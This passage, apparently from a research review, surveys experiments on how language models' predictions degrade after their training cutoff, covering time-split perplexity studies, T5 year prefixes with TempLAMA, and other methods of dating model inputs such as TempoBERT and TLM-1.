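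Other researchers have found much less decay on practical tasks. Agarwal and Nenkova (2022), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, chose four tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on the date: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters, judging whether a product review is positive, and sorting newspaper articles by section. They concluded that models don't necessarily deteriorate, and contrasted this with the perplexity results.

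Much of the contrast comes from measuring different things. Agarwal and Nenkova define deterioration as the change in a fixed model's score from one test year to the next. When they trained RoBERTa to find names using tweets from 2014, its score rose from 67.5 on tweets from 2015 to 77.8 on tweets from 2019. This was probably because the 2019 tweets were easier for RoBERTa, since the versions trained on tweets from 2015, 2016 and 2017 also scored about ten points higher on them than on the 2018 tweets. Relative perplexity avoids this problem of some test years being easier than others.

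They also report a second measure, temporal adaptation, which is how much a more recent training set improves the score on the same test set. This is much closer to the comparison in *Mind the Gap*, and the results are similar. On the 2019 tweets, the version trained on 2018 data scored 80.0, 2.2 points above the one trained on 2014 data. For sorting newspaper articles from the early 2000s, training on recent articles instead of ones from the late 1980s raised the score from 78.2 to 86.6. Newer data helped on average in every task, though the benefit was close to zero for capital letters.

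RoBERTa was pretrained on general text from up to 2019 before the researchers trained it on any of these tasks, so its pretraining data overlapped in time with the test data. Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that this explains their findings, because two older models without the overlap also showed no significant decline on some of the tasks. When they used a model without pretraining, performance fell sharply over time on most tasks.

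*Time Waits for No One!* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) fixed the test period and varied the training period, keeping the amount of training data equal. Across eight tasks, the drop in score over five years ranged from about 1 point for predicting the rating in a restaurant review to as much as 40 for predicting a US politician's party from a tweet. A model trained for the party task on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on tweets from that year but 48.4 on tweets from 2020, while a model trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on the 2020 test.

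A score of 48.4 on a task with two possible answers is no better than guessing. The likely reason is that some clues had reversed. In 2015 a politician attacking the president was probably a Republican, and in 2020 probably a Democrat. The data had also gone from more than two Republican tweets for each Democratic one to the opposite. Luu and colleagues gave the language model extra training on unlabelled tweets from 2020, but this raised the score only from 48.4 to 50.8, because learning how people wrote in 2020 helped little without examples of which party wrote what.

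*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models in Social Media* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) compared models trained on data from before the test period with models trained on equally large datasets that included that period. Models trained only on older data scored lower by an average of 4.5 points on detecting hate speech, 2.4 on finding names, 1.7 on working out which person or thing a name refers to, and 0.8 on sorting tweets by topic. They did no worse at judging sentiment. The affected tasks were those that depend on particular people and events. Part of the hate-speech loss came from a change in how common hateful tweets were. When the researchers corrected for this, the average relative benefit of newer training data fell from 5.2% to 3.1%.

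These results are compatible with a widening perplexity gap. Every word that a model predicts poorly raises its perplexity, while a classifier loses accuracy only if unfamiliar words change its answer. A classifier can label "I regret buying this" as negative without knowing the product's name, but a model predicting the text of next year's reviews would need to predict the product names too. Writing a whole document from the future is much more like predicting text than classifying it.

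### Month by month across the web

News archives and scientific abstracts make up a small part of current models' training data. The closest web-scale equivalent to *Mind the Gap* is the work by Li and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, which trained models month by month on web crawls.

The basic 3-billion-parameter models had an average excess loss of 0.161 nats per token on future months, which means their perplexity was about 17% higher than that of a model of the same size trained on the whole period. The average covers every combination of a model and a later month, so the typical gap between the end of the training data and the test month is between three and four years. The excess was smaller on pages from a set of news sites, at 0.109 nats, and smaller still on Wikipedia pages, at 0.074.

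A collection of web pages can change even when the world does not, which may be why news did not change faster than the web as a whole. Sites come and go, page layouts shift, and the crawler visits a different mix of sites. In these crawls, the share of pages from Wikipedia and from the news sites dropped sharply in 2017. Some of the change therefore came from how the pages were collected, and a model would have to forecast the crawler's behaviour as well as events to predict the next crawl well.

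Li and colleagues also tested models on more specialised text. The table gives the average excess loss on later text for the models they retrained from scratch.

| Test material | Excess loss on later text (nats) |
|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016 | 0.196 |
| Answers on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions | 0.146 |
| Documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995 | 0.015 |
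| Answers to mathematics questions | −0.022 |

On mathematics, the models with older training text did slightly better than the one trained through 2024. Li and colleagues found that web crawls from before 2016 were the most useful for mathematics, so adding later text mostly reduced the share of the most useful text. The gap therefore depends on the content of the training text as well as its age.

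The range also matters for anyone who wants a model to produce future research. A model may predict later mathematical answers almost as well as current ones because their language and methods are stable. This is little evidence that it can anticipate a new method, because nearly all of the loss in such text comes from words that a competent writer would have used in any year.

### Series of models with yearly cutoffs

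Finance researchers have recently built families of models with different training cutoffs, so that they can test trading strategies on past news without using a model trained on text about what happened next. These families can also be used to measure how prediction changes around a cutoff.

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced two such series, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with one model for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT predicts text from left to right, like the other models described here, while ChronoBERT fills in missing words. The team trained the 1999 models on several passes through 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000. They then continued training them on another 65 billion tokens, adding newer text year by year and saving a copy for each year.

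He and colleagues scored all their models on a fixed sample of web pages, and the loss fell as the cutoff advanced. The later models may have improved for reasons other than recency. Each had also read more text, and the steepest fall came in 2013, when the team first added pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The test pages for ChronoBERT came from a cleaned version of the same archive, and a model should improve when it starts reading the kind of text it will be tested on, even if that text is no more recent. The team was trying to build useful models rather than measure decay, and their loss curve can't separate the effect of recency from these other effects.

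In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem. They trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens from the same filtered collection of educational web pages. They sorted pages by crawl date, which keeps out later text, although many pages are older than their crawl date.

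To check the cutoffs, they measured perplexity on headlines about listed companies for each quarter from 2013 to 2024. The 2020 model's perplexity stopped falling in 2020 and then rose steadily, and the other models' perplexity began rising at their own cutoffs. The choice of year made little difference on general tests of language and reasoning. After training to follow instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 39.4 to 41.8. As with the classification tasks, an old cutoff hurts a model most when it has to predict particular names and events.

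The steady rise after the cutoff is weak evidence about extrapolation, because an ideal forecaster's curve should rise too. But Yan and colleagues have released all twelve models, so other researchers can easily make further comparisons. For example, they could score the 2020 and 2024 models on the same headlines from 2023, using the 2024 model as an approximate same-period control. The two models are the same size and were trained on similar amounts of text, so this comparison would be fairer than one between two commercial models of different ages.

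### Whether larger models age more slowly

Today's leading models are much larger than those in the controlled experiments. If a larger model had learned more about how the world changes, the gap between it and a same-period control might grow more slowly over time.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether a larger model could make up for missing recent text. They trained a time-split model with 448 million parameters, about 60% more than the original 287 million, and compared both models with the same smaller control, which was trained on newer text. The larger model's perplexity was 5.5% lower than the original's, but its gap with the control grew at a rate that was not significantly different. By late 2019, the control had overtaken the larger model. This is good evidence that a 60% increase in size doesn't make up for two years of missing text, but weak evidence about much larger models.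 There could still be a difference in growth rates too small to reach significance, and the larger model had no control of its own size.

Li and colleagues compared models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text and measured the same way. The average excess loss on future web pages was 0.154 nats for the smaller models and 0.161 for the larger ones. The figures were 0.105 and 0.109 for news, and 0.072 and 0.074 for Wikipedia. The larger models predicted text better overall, but their excess loss on future text was no smaller and if anything slightly greater.

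The gap may widen with model size because larger models can store more details about particular people and products, so a larger control gains more from training on text about the test period. The larger time-split model could predict later text better than the smaller one and still fall further behind its own control.

Evidence from practical tasks is mixed on whether larger models deteriorate more over time. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes models whose general training text ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. Even after further training on examples from the test year, models with 1.5 billion parameters lost an average of 0.4 points for each year between their general training and the test, while models with 20 million parameters lost close to zero. Agarwal and Nenkova tested models with 65 to 355 million parameters and found that the larger ones deteriorated less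 on most tasks. They suggest that smaller models retain less from their general training and so depend more on the dated examples used for further training.

Tests of larger models lack a proper control. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind the web crawls) tested 14 models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on text from 2017 to 2023. It measured how far each model could compress the text, which is equivalent to measuring the model's loss because well-predicted text takes fewer bits to store.

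Their most informative comparison is between two generations of Meta's models. Most of LLaMA's training text came from before the end of 2020, while Llama 2's cutoff was September 2022. On BBC news the two performed about equally well until early 2020. LLaMA then worsened quickly, while Llama 2 stayed level until its own cutoff and worsened after that. Until September 2022, Llama 2 serves as a control for LLaMA, though a rough one, because Meta changed more than the training dates between generations. After that, neither model can serve as a control for the other. The results confirm that models of this size also go out of date, but not whether they do so faster or slower than small ones.

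*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), the most recent large comparison, tested 80 models on text from July 2026. Larger models predicted this text better. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the average compressed size fell from 8.6% of the original for the model with 0.8 billion parameters to 6.6% for the one with 9 billion. But larger models may be better at predicting text from any period, and without a same-period control we can't tell whether they lost less by being out of date.

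In these results, a model's age can matter less than the text it was trained on. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which Meta released in 2024, compressed the July 2026 news to 8.0% of its original size. The much newer Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters compressed the news less, to 8.6%, although it did better on scientific papers and most kinds of code.

Nobody appears to have published a test with a same-period control of how quickly the gap grows in models much larger than 3 billion parameters. Such a test would require training a large model at least twice, once with the recent text and once without it, and the version with the deliberately old cutoff would have little commercial use. It is unknown how quickly predictions worsen with time in the larger models that people would ask for documents from the future.

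## Telling the model the year: the date-prefix experiments on T5

The models in the time-split experiments had no input that gave an article's date. Dhingra and colleagues added one by training a version of T5 on news sentences that began with the year of publication, as in "year: 2018". The training news ran from 2010 to 2018, and they tested the model on 2019 and 2020 as well. On those later years it beat a matching model without the year, because the year helped it keep giving the answers from 2018, many of which were still correct. None of their models predicted the facts that changed after the training period.

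### Filling in names, given a year

In this experiment, T5 doesn't write text from left to right. It receives a sentence with a gap and fills the gap. Dhingra and colleagues write the task as

P(y | x, t)

where y is the missing words, x is the rest of the sentence and t is the year. Adding t took no new machinery, because the year goes into the input as ordinary text. One example from 2017 is a sentence about the pound and the euro, which mentions that "the ___ election could hit euro". The model should answer "French".

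Software finds the names and dates in the text automatically, and the gaps always cover one of these. Filling in a name usually tests knowledge, rather than the grammar needed to fill in a word like "the". The perplexities in this study are therefore averages over some of the hardest words in the text, and can't be compared with those in *Mind the Gap*, which cover every word.

The team compared three ways of training on the same news, a million articles a year from the CustomNews collection. The Uniform model is trained on all the sentences in shuffled order, without the year. The Temporal model is trained on the same shuffled sentences, with the year in front of each one. The Yearly model is a set of nine models, each with extra training on a single year. A question about 2014 goes to the 2014 model, and a question about any year after 2018 goes to the 2018 model. Uniform and Temporal have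 737 million parameters each, and the nine Yearly models have 6.6 billion in total.

A single model trained on text from all nine years, labelled by year, may have an advantage in forecasting. It could in principle learn and continue patterns that a model trained only on text from 2018 can't learn, such as the football World Cup taking place every four years or the NBA crowning a basketball champion every year.

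### TempLAMA, a test of facts that change

To test knowledge of changing facts, the team built TempLAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions, each labeled with a year. They started from a November 2020 snapshot of Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts started and stopped being true. They looked for questions whose answers changed over time, kept the nine kinds of fact with the most such questions, and wrote a sentence template for each kind, such as "[person] plays for ___". They filled each template with the 1,000 most frequent subjects and made a separate question for every year in which an answer held. For example, the answer for Cristiano Ronaldo is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019.

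The result is 50,310 questions covering 2010 to 2020. Sports teams and employers account for 36% of them and heads of government for 8%. The others concern positions held, political parties, head coaches, chairpersons, owners and places of education.

The models learned the format by training on a small share of the questions. No subject appears in both these questions and the test questions, so a model could only have learned the test answers from the news or from T5's original training. The score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

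### Averaging and forgetting

Dhingra and colleagues expected two problems in models trained without dates. One is averaging, the blending of years seen earlier in the example of LeBron James's team. In practice, Uniform often named whoever had been most prominent over the nine years as a whole, and adding the year corrected some of these answers:

| Question | Year | Uniform (no year) | Temporal (with the year) |
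|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government of the United Kingdom | 2011 | Theresa May | David Cameron |
| Position held by Theresa May | 2014 | Prime minister | Home secretary |
| Team of Peyton Manning | 2014 | Indianapolis Colts | Denver Broncos |
| Head coach of Real Madrid | 2015 | Zinedine Zidane | Carlo Ancelotti |
| Head of government of New York City | 2016 | Michael Bloomberg | Bill de Blasio |

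Each of Uniform's answers was right for some other year. The team picked these examples from questions that Temporal got right and Uniform got wrong, so they show what kind of error adding the year corrects, but not how often it does so. The average effect was small. For the training years, adding the year raised F1 on TempLAMA from 28.1 to 29.6. Training on news made a much larger difference, since a version of T5 trained on the question format but not on this news scored 17.8.

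The other problem is forgetting, where a model loses facts from periods that its training text covers thinly. This was clear in the single-year models, whose scores dropped quickly on questions about earlier years and even further on questions about later ones. They beat Uniform on facts that lasted less than five years but did worse on facts that lasted longer. Temporal was a compromise between the two and had the best overall average.

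Adding the year to the input helped larger models more on TempLAMA. It slightly lowered F1 at 110 million parameters, from 20.7 to 20.5, but raised it by 1.6 points at the standard size and 2.1 points at 11 billion parameters. These averages cover all eleven years, nine of which were in the training text, so they mainly show that a larger model can store more dated facts.

Newer models still have the averaging problem. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office-holder. When the question had no date, every model gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one in slightly over half of the cases. Often the model hadn't learned the later name. When it had learned that name but still gave the earlier one a higher probability, adding a date to the question led it to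 give the later name 61% to 81% of the time. All the dates fell within the later holder's time in office, so the gain is in recall.

Labelled years also make a model easier to update. Dhingra and colleagues continued training both models on a mixture of news from 2019 and older news. Uniform improved on 2019 but got worse on earlier years. Temporal got only slightly worse on earlier years as long as no more than 60% of the mixture was new. With an even mixture, 10,000 extra training steps gave the same performance as retraining from scratch for 300,000 steps. The labels probably help because a fact labelled 2019 doesn't have to overwrite the one labelled 2018.

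### No model predicted the changes of 2019 and 2020

The table gives F1 for the training years and for the two years that followed.

| Model | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| Yearly | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Temporal | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

On TempLAMA, adding the year raised scores by 1.5 points in the training period and 2.4 points afterwards. Dhingra and colleagues examined the individual answers and found that Temporal's advantage in the later period came from facts that had stayed the same. No model could predict the facts that had changed since training. With "year: 2019" in front, Temporal tends to give the answer for 2018, which is often still right, while Uniform, which sees no year, may name someone who was prominent earlier in the decade. For the chair of the Federal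 Reserve, the US central bank, in 2019, Uniform named Janet Yellen, and Temporal correctly named Jerome Powell, who had taken over in February 2018.

The Yearly scores support this reading. For 2019 and 2020, Yearly is the 2018 model with no date in its input, so it makes a persistence forecast. Temporal's lead over Yearly on TempLAMA fell from 1.1 points in the training years to 0.4 points in the later ones. If Temporal had learned to continue trends, its lead over a model that can't do so should have grown.

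One published example seems to be an exception, but it is more likely to be leakage than a prediction. Asked for Nigel Farage's party in 2019, Temporal answered "Brexit Party", which was new that year. The public T5 model the team started from had trained on web text collected in April 2019, when the party was already in the news.

A good forecaster would usually name the incumbent, so a model that fails to name successors isn't necessarily failing to extrapolate. But some changes were settled before the training text ended. Jair Bolsonaro, for example, won Brazil's presidential election in October 2018 and took office on 1 January 2019. The study doesn't score announced changes separately. If the models missed those too, as the general finding implies, they failed to use information in their training text.

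The models' recall of facts was also patchy. Temporal's F1 was below 30 even for the years covered by its training data, so it missed most of the facts in the test. A model that can't name a team's coach in 2018 has little basis for estimating who will coach it in 2020.

### What the year did for perplexity

Perplexity can reward a model for suitable doubt even when its first choice is wrong. These are the figures for gaps in news sentences:

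| Model | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 11.68 | 14.37 | 23% |
| Yearly | 13.62 | 23.30 | 71% |
| Temporal | 11.33 | 13.58 | 20% |

Adding the year lowered the loss relative to Uniform by about 0.03 nats per token in the training years and about 0.057 nats in the later years. The benefit nearly doubled, but it removed only about an eighth of the rise in Uniform's loss.

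Some of the extra benefit may come from copying the date in the prefix. The gaps include dates, so a model given "year: 2019" can fill in a missing "2019" without having learned anything about that year. The study doesn't report results for names and dates separately.

Yearly did far worse than the others on text from 2019 and 2020. On news from the training years, its top predictions were the most accurate of the three, but its perplexity was already the highest, which suggests that it was too confident when it was wrong. Dhingra and colleagues conclude that training on more data helps text prediction more than training on the right period.

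The study has no same-period control, so none of the rises measures the effect of age alone. The later sentences may have been harder, since a version of T5 not trained on this news also did worse on the later years, with perplexity rising 12%, from 26.11 to 29.22. The comparison between Uniform and Temporal is more reliable, because both models filled the same gaps after training on the same articles for the same number of steps.

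### Confidence about the years up to 2029

A model that can't name the next office-holder could still assign the current one a lower probability for later years. To test this, the team took the TempLAMA questions that each model had answered correctly for 2018, changed the year to each one from 2019 to 2029, and recorded the log-probability of the same answer. They compared questions that had a single answer throughout 2010–20 with questions that had several.

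The models' confidence in the 2018 answer fell as the year advanced. In Temporal, it fell faster for facts that had more than one answer than for facts that had only one, and this gap was larger than in the other models. Temporal had apparently learned that facts that have changed before are likely to change again.

These curves don't show where the lost probability went. As the year moves towards 2029, a model may shift probability from Theresa May to plausible successors, or back to David Cameron, who fills the same blank in text from the first half of the 2010s. Either shift would lower its confidence in May, but only the first would help someone who wanted a plausible document from 2029.

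In a second test, Dhingra and colleagues wrote 86 questions about the future whose answers had to be either one of the 200 largest US cities or one of 249 countries. They sorted the questions by how often they expected the answer to change:

| Expected change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Frequent | Where the Super Bowl will take place; which country the Tour de France winner is from |
| Rare | Where Tesla has its headquarters; where LeBron James plays |
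| Never | Where the Space Needle is; which city is the capital of Texas |

They didn't try to check whether the answers were correct, since in 2021 nobody knew most of them. They measured entropy instead, which is the average loss a model would expect if its own probabilities were right:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer, and about 7.6 bits when it spreads its probability evenly over 200 cities. A sensible forecaster's entropy should be higher for the city hosting the Super Bowl than for the city where the Space Needle is, and the difference should grow for years further in the future.

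Uniform and Temporal both put the three groups in the right order, and their predictions became less certain in later years. In Temporal, entropy for facts that rarely or never change stayed nearly flat until 2022 and then began to rise. The T5 model without news training made confident predictions for all three groups in every year, although its accuracy was low.

### Why this is a limited form of extrapolation

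The model becomes less confident about changeable facts, which is part of what extrapolation requires. This is the study's best evidence that prefixing a year beyond the training data can do more than reproduce the model's 2018 predictions, but the effect has clear limits.

The benefit lasted only until about 2022, roughly four years after the training news ended. Beyond that, Temporal's confidence fell even on the location of the Space Needle. The model may have been reacting to an unfamiliar year rather than estimating how much would change. An unfamiliar year might weaken all its answers, starting with those it had learned less firmly, such as facts with several answers in the training text. Testing unfamiliar years in the past, such as 2003, could help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include that test.

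The tests also check only whether confidence rises or falls, not how fast. If one in five officeholders leaves each year, the log-probability a model gives the current holder should fall by about 0.22 nats a year. The team didn't compare the models' curves with real turnover rates, so the models' confidence may have fallen much too slowly or much too fast.

Answers that change often can still be predictable. By the end of 2018, the National Football League had already named host cities for the Super Bowl up to 2024 and had approved the Raiders' move from Oakland to Las Vegas. A well-informed forecaster would have been fairly sure of the 2021 host city and would have predicted the Raiders' move at the right time. This test counts high entropy on such questions as a success, but high entropy may only reflect missing information about published plans. The researchers warn that entropy mixes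 real unpredictability with a model's lack of information, and that their 86 hand-picked questions are probably biased.

When the team added six more years of training news, going back to 2004, Temporal's F1 on news from 2019 and 2020 fell from 29.5 to 28.8. They think a model of this size had too many facts to memorise. The added years also gave it more examples of how facts change, but any benefit from these didn't make up for the loss.

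### Which facts will change, according to newer models

A model may assign a low probability to an answer because the fact changes over time, or because several answers are correct at once, as in "France shares a border with ___." *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) separated the two causes by including fixed facts with several answers as a control. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average probability of the answer's first token was 0.55 for fixed facts with one answer, 0.41 for fixed facts with several, and 0.28 for facts that change over time. The order was the same in the other five models. A simple classifier could also tell changeable facts from fixed ones using the models' internal states, usually with more than 80% accuracy, even for kinds of fact it hadn't trained on.

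Most of these models were also more likely to use a new answer stated in the prompt when the fact could change over time. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the *MuLan* questions using a second measure, though the results on another dataset were mixed. A user can therefore state an assumed change in the prompt, such as a new prime minister, without relying on the model to predict it.

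Models are better at identifying which facts change than at reflecting this in their probabilities. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on whether the answers to various questions would stay the same over time. The best, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.875 out of 1, compared with 0.637 for random answers. But the models' uncertainty when answering the questions correlated only weakly, at 0.17 to 0.35, with whether the answers change. A model could therefore state correctly that coaches move often and still name the old coach in a match report from 2030.

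In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models about office-holders, coaches and owners in years after the models' training cutoffs. The entropy of the output was almost useless for detecting which facts had since changed. A classifier trained on the models' internal states did much better, scoring 0.83 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The classifier may have partly learned which kinds of post change hands faster. Even that would be useful for a forecast, but the models' confidence didn't reflect it.

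In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained small models to predict how long facts stay true. For facts taken from real search queries, 65% of the predictions were within three years of the truth, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. Zhang and Choi then used the predictions to lower the confidence of question-answering systems that had learned answers from 2018, 48% of which had changed by 2021. This cut calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 50% to 60%. So at least part of the poor calibration is avoidable, even if the new answers are unpredictable.

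### How a year selects an answer

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used TempLAMA to study what happens inside four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters when the year in a question changes. They gave each model the same question with two different years, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club in 2010 and in 2020, and copied the internal state at the person's name from one run into the other. The prediction shifted towards the club that matched the copied state, while predictions for the person's other clubs hardly changed.

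They also tested whether the year adds the same adjustment for everyone. An adjustment estimated from other people reproduced at most about a quarter of the year's effect. The year seems mostly to select among answers the model has stored for each person.

The model has no stored answer to select for 2030. Niwa and colleagues used only questions that the models could answer correctly, so their results don't show what happens when there is no stored answer. They also studied models that weren't specially trained with date labels. But if most of the effect of a year is specific to each person, a model can't apply a general "one year later" step to all its stored facts. That fits the T5 result, where a new year mostly produced the latest stored answer.

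In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, Herel, Bartek and colleagues (2024) tested a model on dates past its training cutoff. They put dates in front of two sentences, one naming Donald Trump as US president and the other naming Joe Biden, and measured the probability that a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 assigned to each. The probabilities changed roughly in line with the two men's terms. The researchers describe the results for dates after 2023, when the training data ended, as extrapolated trends. But the test covers only one office and two names, both of them former or current presidents, so it can't distinguish a trend from a return to an earlier answer.

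### How the test differs from a request for a future document

The T5 experiment was an easier test than writing a document from 2030. The original T5 checkpoint had already been trained on web text from early 2019, which could only have helped with that year's questions. The prefix "year: 2019" never appeared in the news training, but the number 2019 did, because articles from 2018 and earlier often mention the coming year's budgets, elections and tournaments. These advantages make the model's failure to predict changes more striking, but they also make its success in keeping old facts weaker evidence about years that writers seldom mention.

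Yearly labels also favour models that repeat old answers, because TempLAMA accepts every answer that was true at some point in the year. Theresa May and Boris Johnson were both prime minister during 2019, so a model that repeats its correct 2018 answer for 2019 is marked right. Finer dates would be harder for a model to use. Herel and colleagues tested whether models could match about 8,000 news events to their dates. The best model picked the right year for 55% of them, and when it had the right year, it picked the right month 42% of the time.

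The date prefix gives the date of writing in the news data, but the year in which a fact is true in TempLAMA. The questions about the future blur this distinction because they use "will", as someone writing before the event would. Some of the measured uncertainty may therefore reflect a present-day writer's speculation about 2025 rather than a prediction of text written that year.

The experiments differ most from writing about a future year in how much of the text the model has to supply. In one test sentence from 2020, someone accuses Liverpool of "crossing the line" during a win over "his Chelsea side", and the model has to fill in Frank Lampard. The rest of the sentence comes from a real article, whereas a model writing about 2030 would have to invent the match, the accusation and the manager. Dhingra and colleagues never asked their models to write an article, so the experiments can't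 show whether a model given a later year would write an ordinary news report or present-day speculation with a new date.

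## Other ways to give a model a date, and whether they reach past the training data

The T5 prefix contains the year in ordinary digits, so the model can take "year: 2029" as input even though no training article had that label. Researchers have tried many other ways to give a model a date. Only two of these attempts included a test on documents dated after all of the model's training text, and in both, the input supplied most of the facts along with the date.

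### The problem of an unseen year

A language model converts every token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. These numbers start at more or less arbitrary values, and training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. Suppose developers add 30 tokens, one for each year from 1990 to 2019, and start every training document with the one for its year. By the end of training, each token's embedding can shift the model's predictions towards the language of that year. But a token for 2025 would never have appeared in training, so its embedding would still have roughly its starting values, which don't encode that 2025 comes after 2019, or even that it is a year.

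Writing the year in digits avoids this, because the model has learned the digits from other text. Another solution is to treat the year as a quantity and multiply a learned vector by it, so that 2025 produces an input in line with those for earlier years. In both cases the model can process the new date, but it has had no training on what documents from that date look like.

*Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* (Cao and Wang, 2022) compared these two ways of giving a model the date on later text. The paper trained BART, a model that turns one text into another, to write the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia biography from its infobox, the panel of facts beside the article. The dataset has 4.3 million dated revisions from 2004 to 2021. One version of the model received the date as a sentence, such as "Today is 18 January 2015." Another received learned vectors for the day, month and year,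 each scaled by its value. One test set came from the same period as the training data and the other from later revisions, and neither included anyone from the training set. The scores are for the versions that added the date to the part of BART that reads the input. They are in BLEU, which measures overlap with the real paragraph on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Date in the input | Same period | Later revisions | Drop |
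|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.81 | 30.48 | 0.33 |
| Sentence | 31.27 | 30.76 | 0.51 |
| Scaled vectors | 31.50 | 31.22 | 0.28 |

The scaled vectors performed best on later text, and their performance dropped the least. Cao and Wang suspect this was because the model hardly used the vectors. When they changed the dates on 2,000 examples, the model's output changed little, and the changes they inspected were unrelated to time.

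The version with the sentence responded to the date, though not always sensibly. Given a February 2017 news report on News Corp's results, it wrote of a loss for "the three months to December". When Cao and Wang changed the date to August, it wrote "the second quarter". With a date in early March, it reported a loss for the first three months of the year, even though those months weren't over.

The biography task requires little prediction, because if someone has a new job, the infobox lists it and the model only has to put it into a sentence. The small drop on later revisions is therefore similar to the reading-comprehension result in *Mind the Gap*.

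### Year tokens that the model also has to guess

Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2021), in *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, gave each period its own token. Their model, TempoBERT, starts from BERT, a Google model with 110 million parameters that fills gaps in text. They put the date token in front of each sentence, hid some of the tokens, and trained the model to restore them. The model can use a visible date to fill in missing words, and has to infer a hidden date from the rest of the sentence. Hiding the date, which they call time masking, worked best when they did it much more often than they hid ordinary words.

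Rosin and colleagues tested how well TempoBERT could date *New York Times* sentences from 1981 to 2020. It picked the right decade for 52.7% of sentences and the right year for 9.2%, compared with 25% and 2.5% for guessing. A BERT model trained only to date sentences did barely better on years, at 9.7%, so a single sentence probably contains few clues to its year. They divided the sentences into training and test sets at random, so every test year also appeared in training.

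Time masking may also train a model to rely less on the dates it is given. For the dating test, the team selected the date token 90% of the time, then hid 80% of the selected tokens, replaced 10% with a random date and left 10% unchanged. The model therefore received the true date in about 19% of cases and a random one in about 9%, so roughly a third of the dates it received were false. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, advise using only genuine labels.

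Rosin and Radinsky (2022), in *Temporal Attention for Language Models*, built the date into the model's attention mechanism instead, which determines how much each word's representation draws on every other word. In ordinary attention, each word has a query vector q and a key vector k, and the score between two words is the product q·k. Temporal attention adds a matrix T, computed from a learned vector for each word's date:

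attention = softmax(Q (TᵀT / ‖T‖) Kᵀ / √d) V

Q and K hold the queries and keys, V holds the information that words pass to each other, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. If all the words share one date vector t, the score between a word with query q and a word with key k is proportional to (q·t)(k·t), so the date determines which features of the words the model compares. With an untrained vector for a future year, the model would compare words by arbitrary features throughout the text.

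The researchers used this model to find words whose meanings had changed between two periods in each language, such as 1810–1860 and 1960–2010 for English. The correlation between the model's ranking of 37 English words and human judgments was 0.520, compared with 0.467 for TempoBERT. They did not try a third period, for which the model would have had no trained vector.

### TLM-1 and the curve of years

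In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) applied TempoBERT's approach to general American English and suggested a way to reach years after the training data. They made their model, TLM-1, by further training Ettin, a gap-filling model with 400 million parameters, on the Corpus of Contemporary American English. They used about 750 million words of dated speech, fiction, journalism, academic writing and subtitles from 1990 to 2019, and left out the corpus's blogs and other web pages, which were all from 2012. Each passage begins with one of 30 tokens that mark the year.

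The training objective combines dating the text with filling its gaps:

loss = 0.5 × (loss on the hidden year) + 1.0 × (loss on the hidden words)

TLM-1 is trained with the year hidden 90% of the time and about 20% of the text tokens hidden, in runs of up to four. In TempoBERT, the year counts as just one of the passage's tokens, so it has little weight when the passage is long. Duderstadt and Helm found they had to raise the year's weight for TLM-1 to date documents well enough. By the end of training, TLM-1 predicted the right year 70% of the time and the right hidden word 54% of the time.

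Its knowledge of the years did not carry over reliably to filling gaps. With "President ___ made a speech today", TLM-1 put Obama first for every year from 1990 to 2019. Duderstadt and Helm attribute this to the base model, which learned from undated text, or to an imbalance in the training data. They got around it by using the model's dating ability with Bayes' rule:

P(word | text, year) = P(word | text) × P(year | text and word) / P(year | text)

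They replaced the first factor, which favoured Obama, with equal probabilities for the four most likely names. As an invented example, suppose TLM-1 gives 1995 a probability of 9% when the name is Clinton and 1% when it is any of the other three. Clinton's probability for 1995 is then 9/(9 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 75%. With this method, the model recovered each president's term.

This works well for studying the past but poorly for writing about the future. To generate a future document, the model has to change its words directly in response to the year, which it failed to do for this sentence. The workaround needs a probability for the requested year, but TLM-1 can only choose among the 30 years it was trained on. It also needs a list of candidate words, which may not include a future president.

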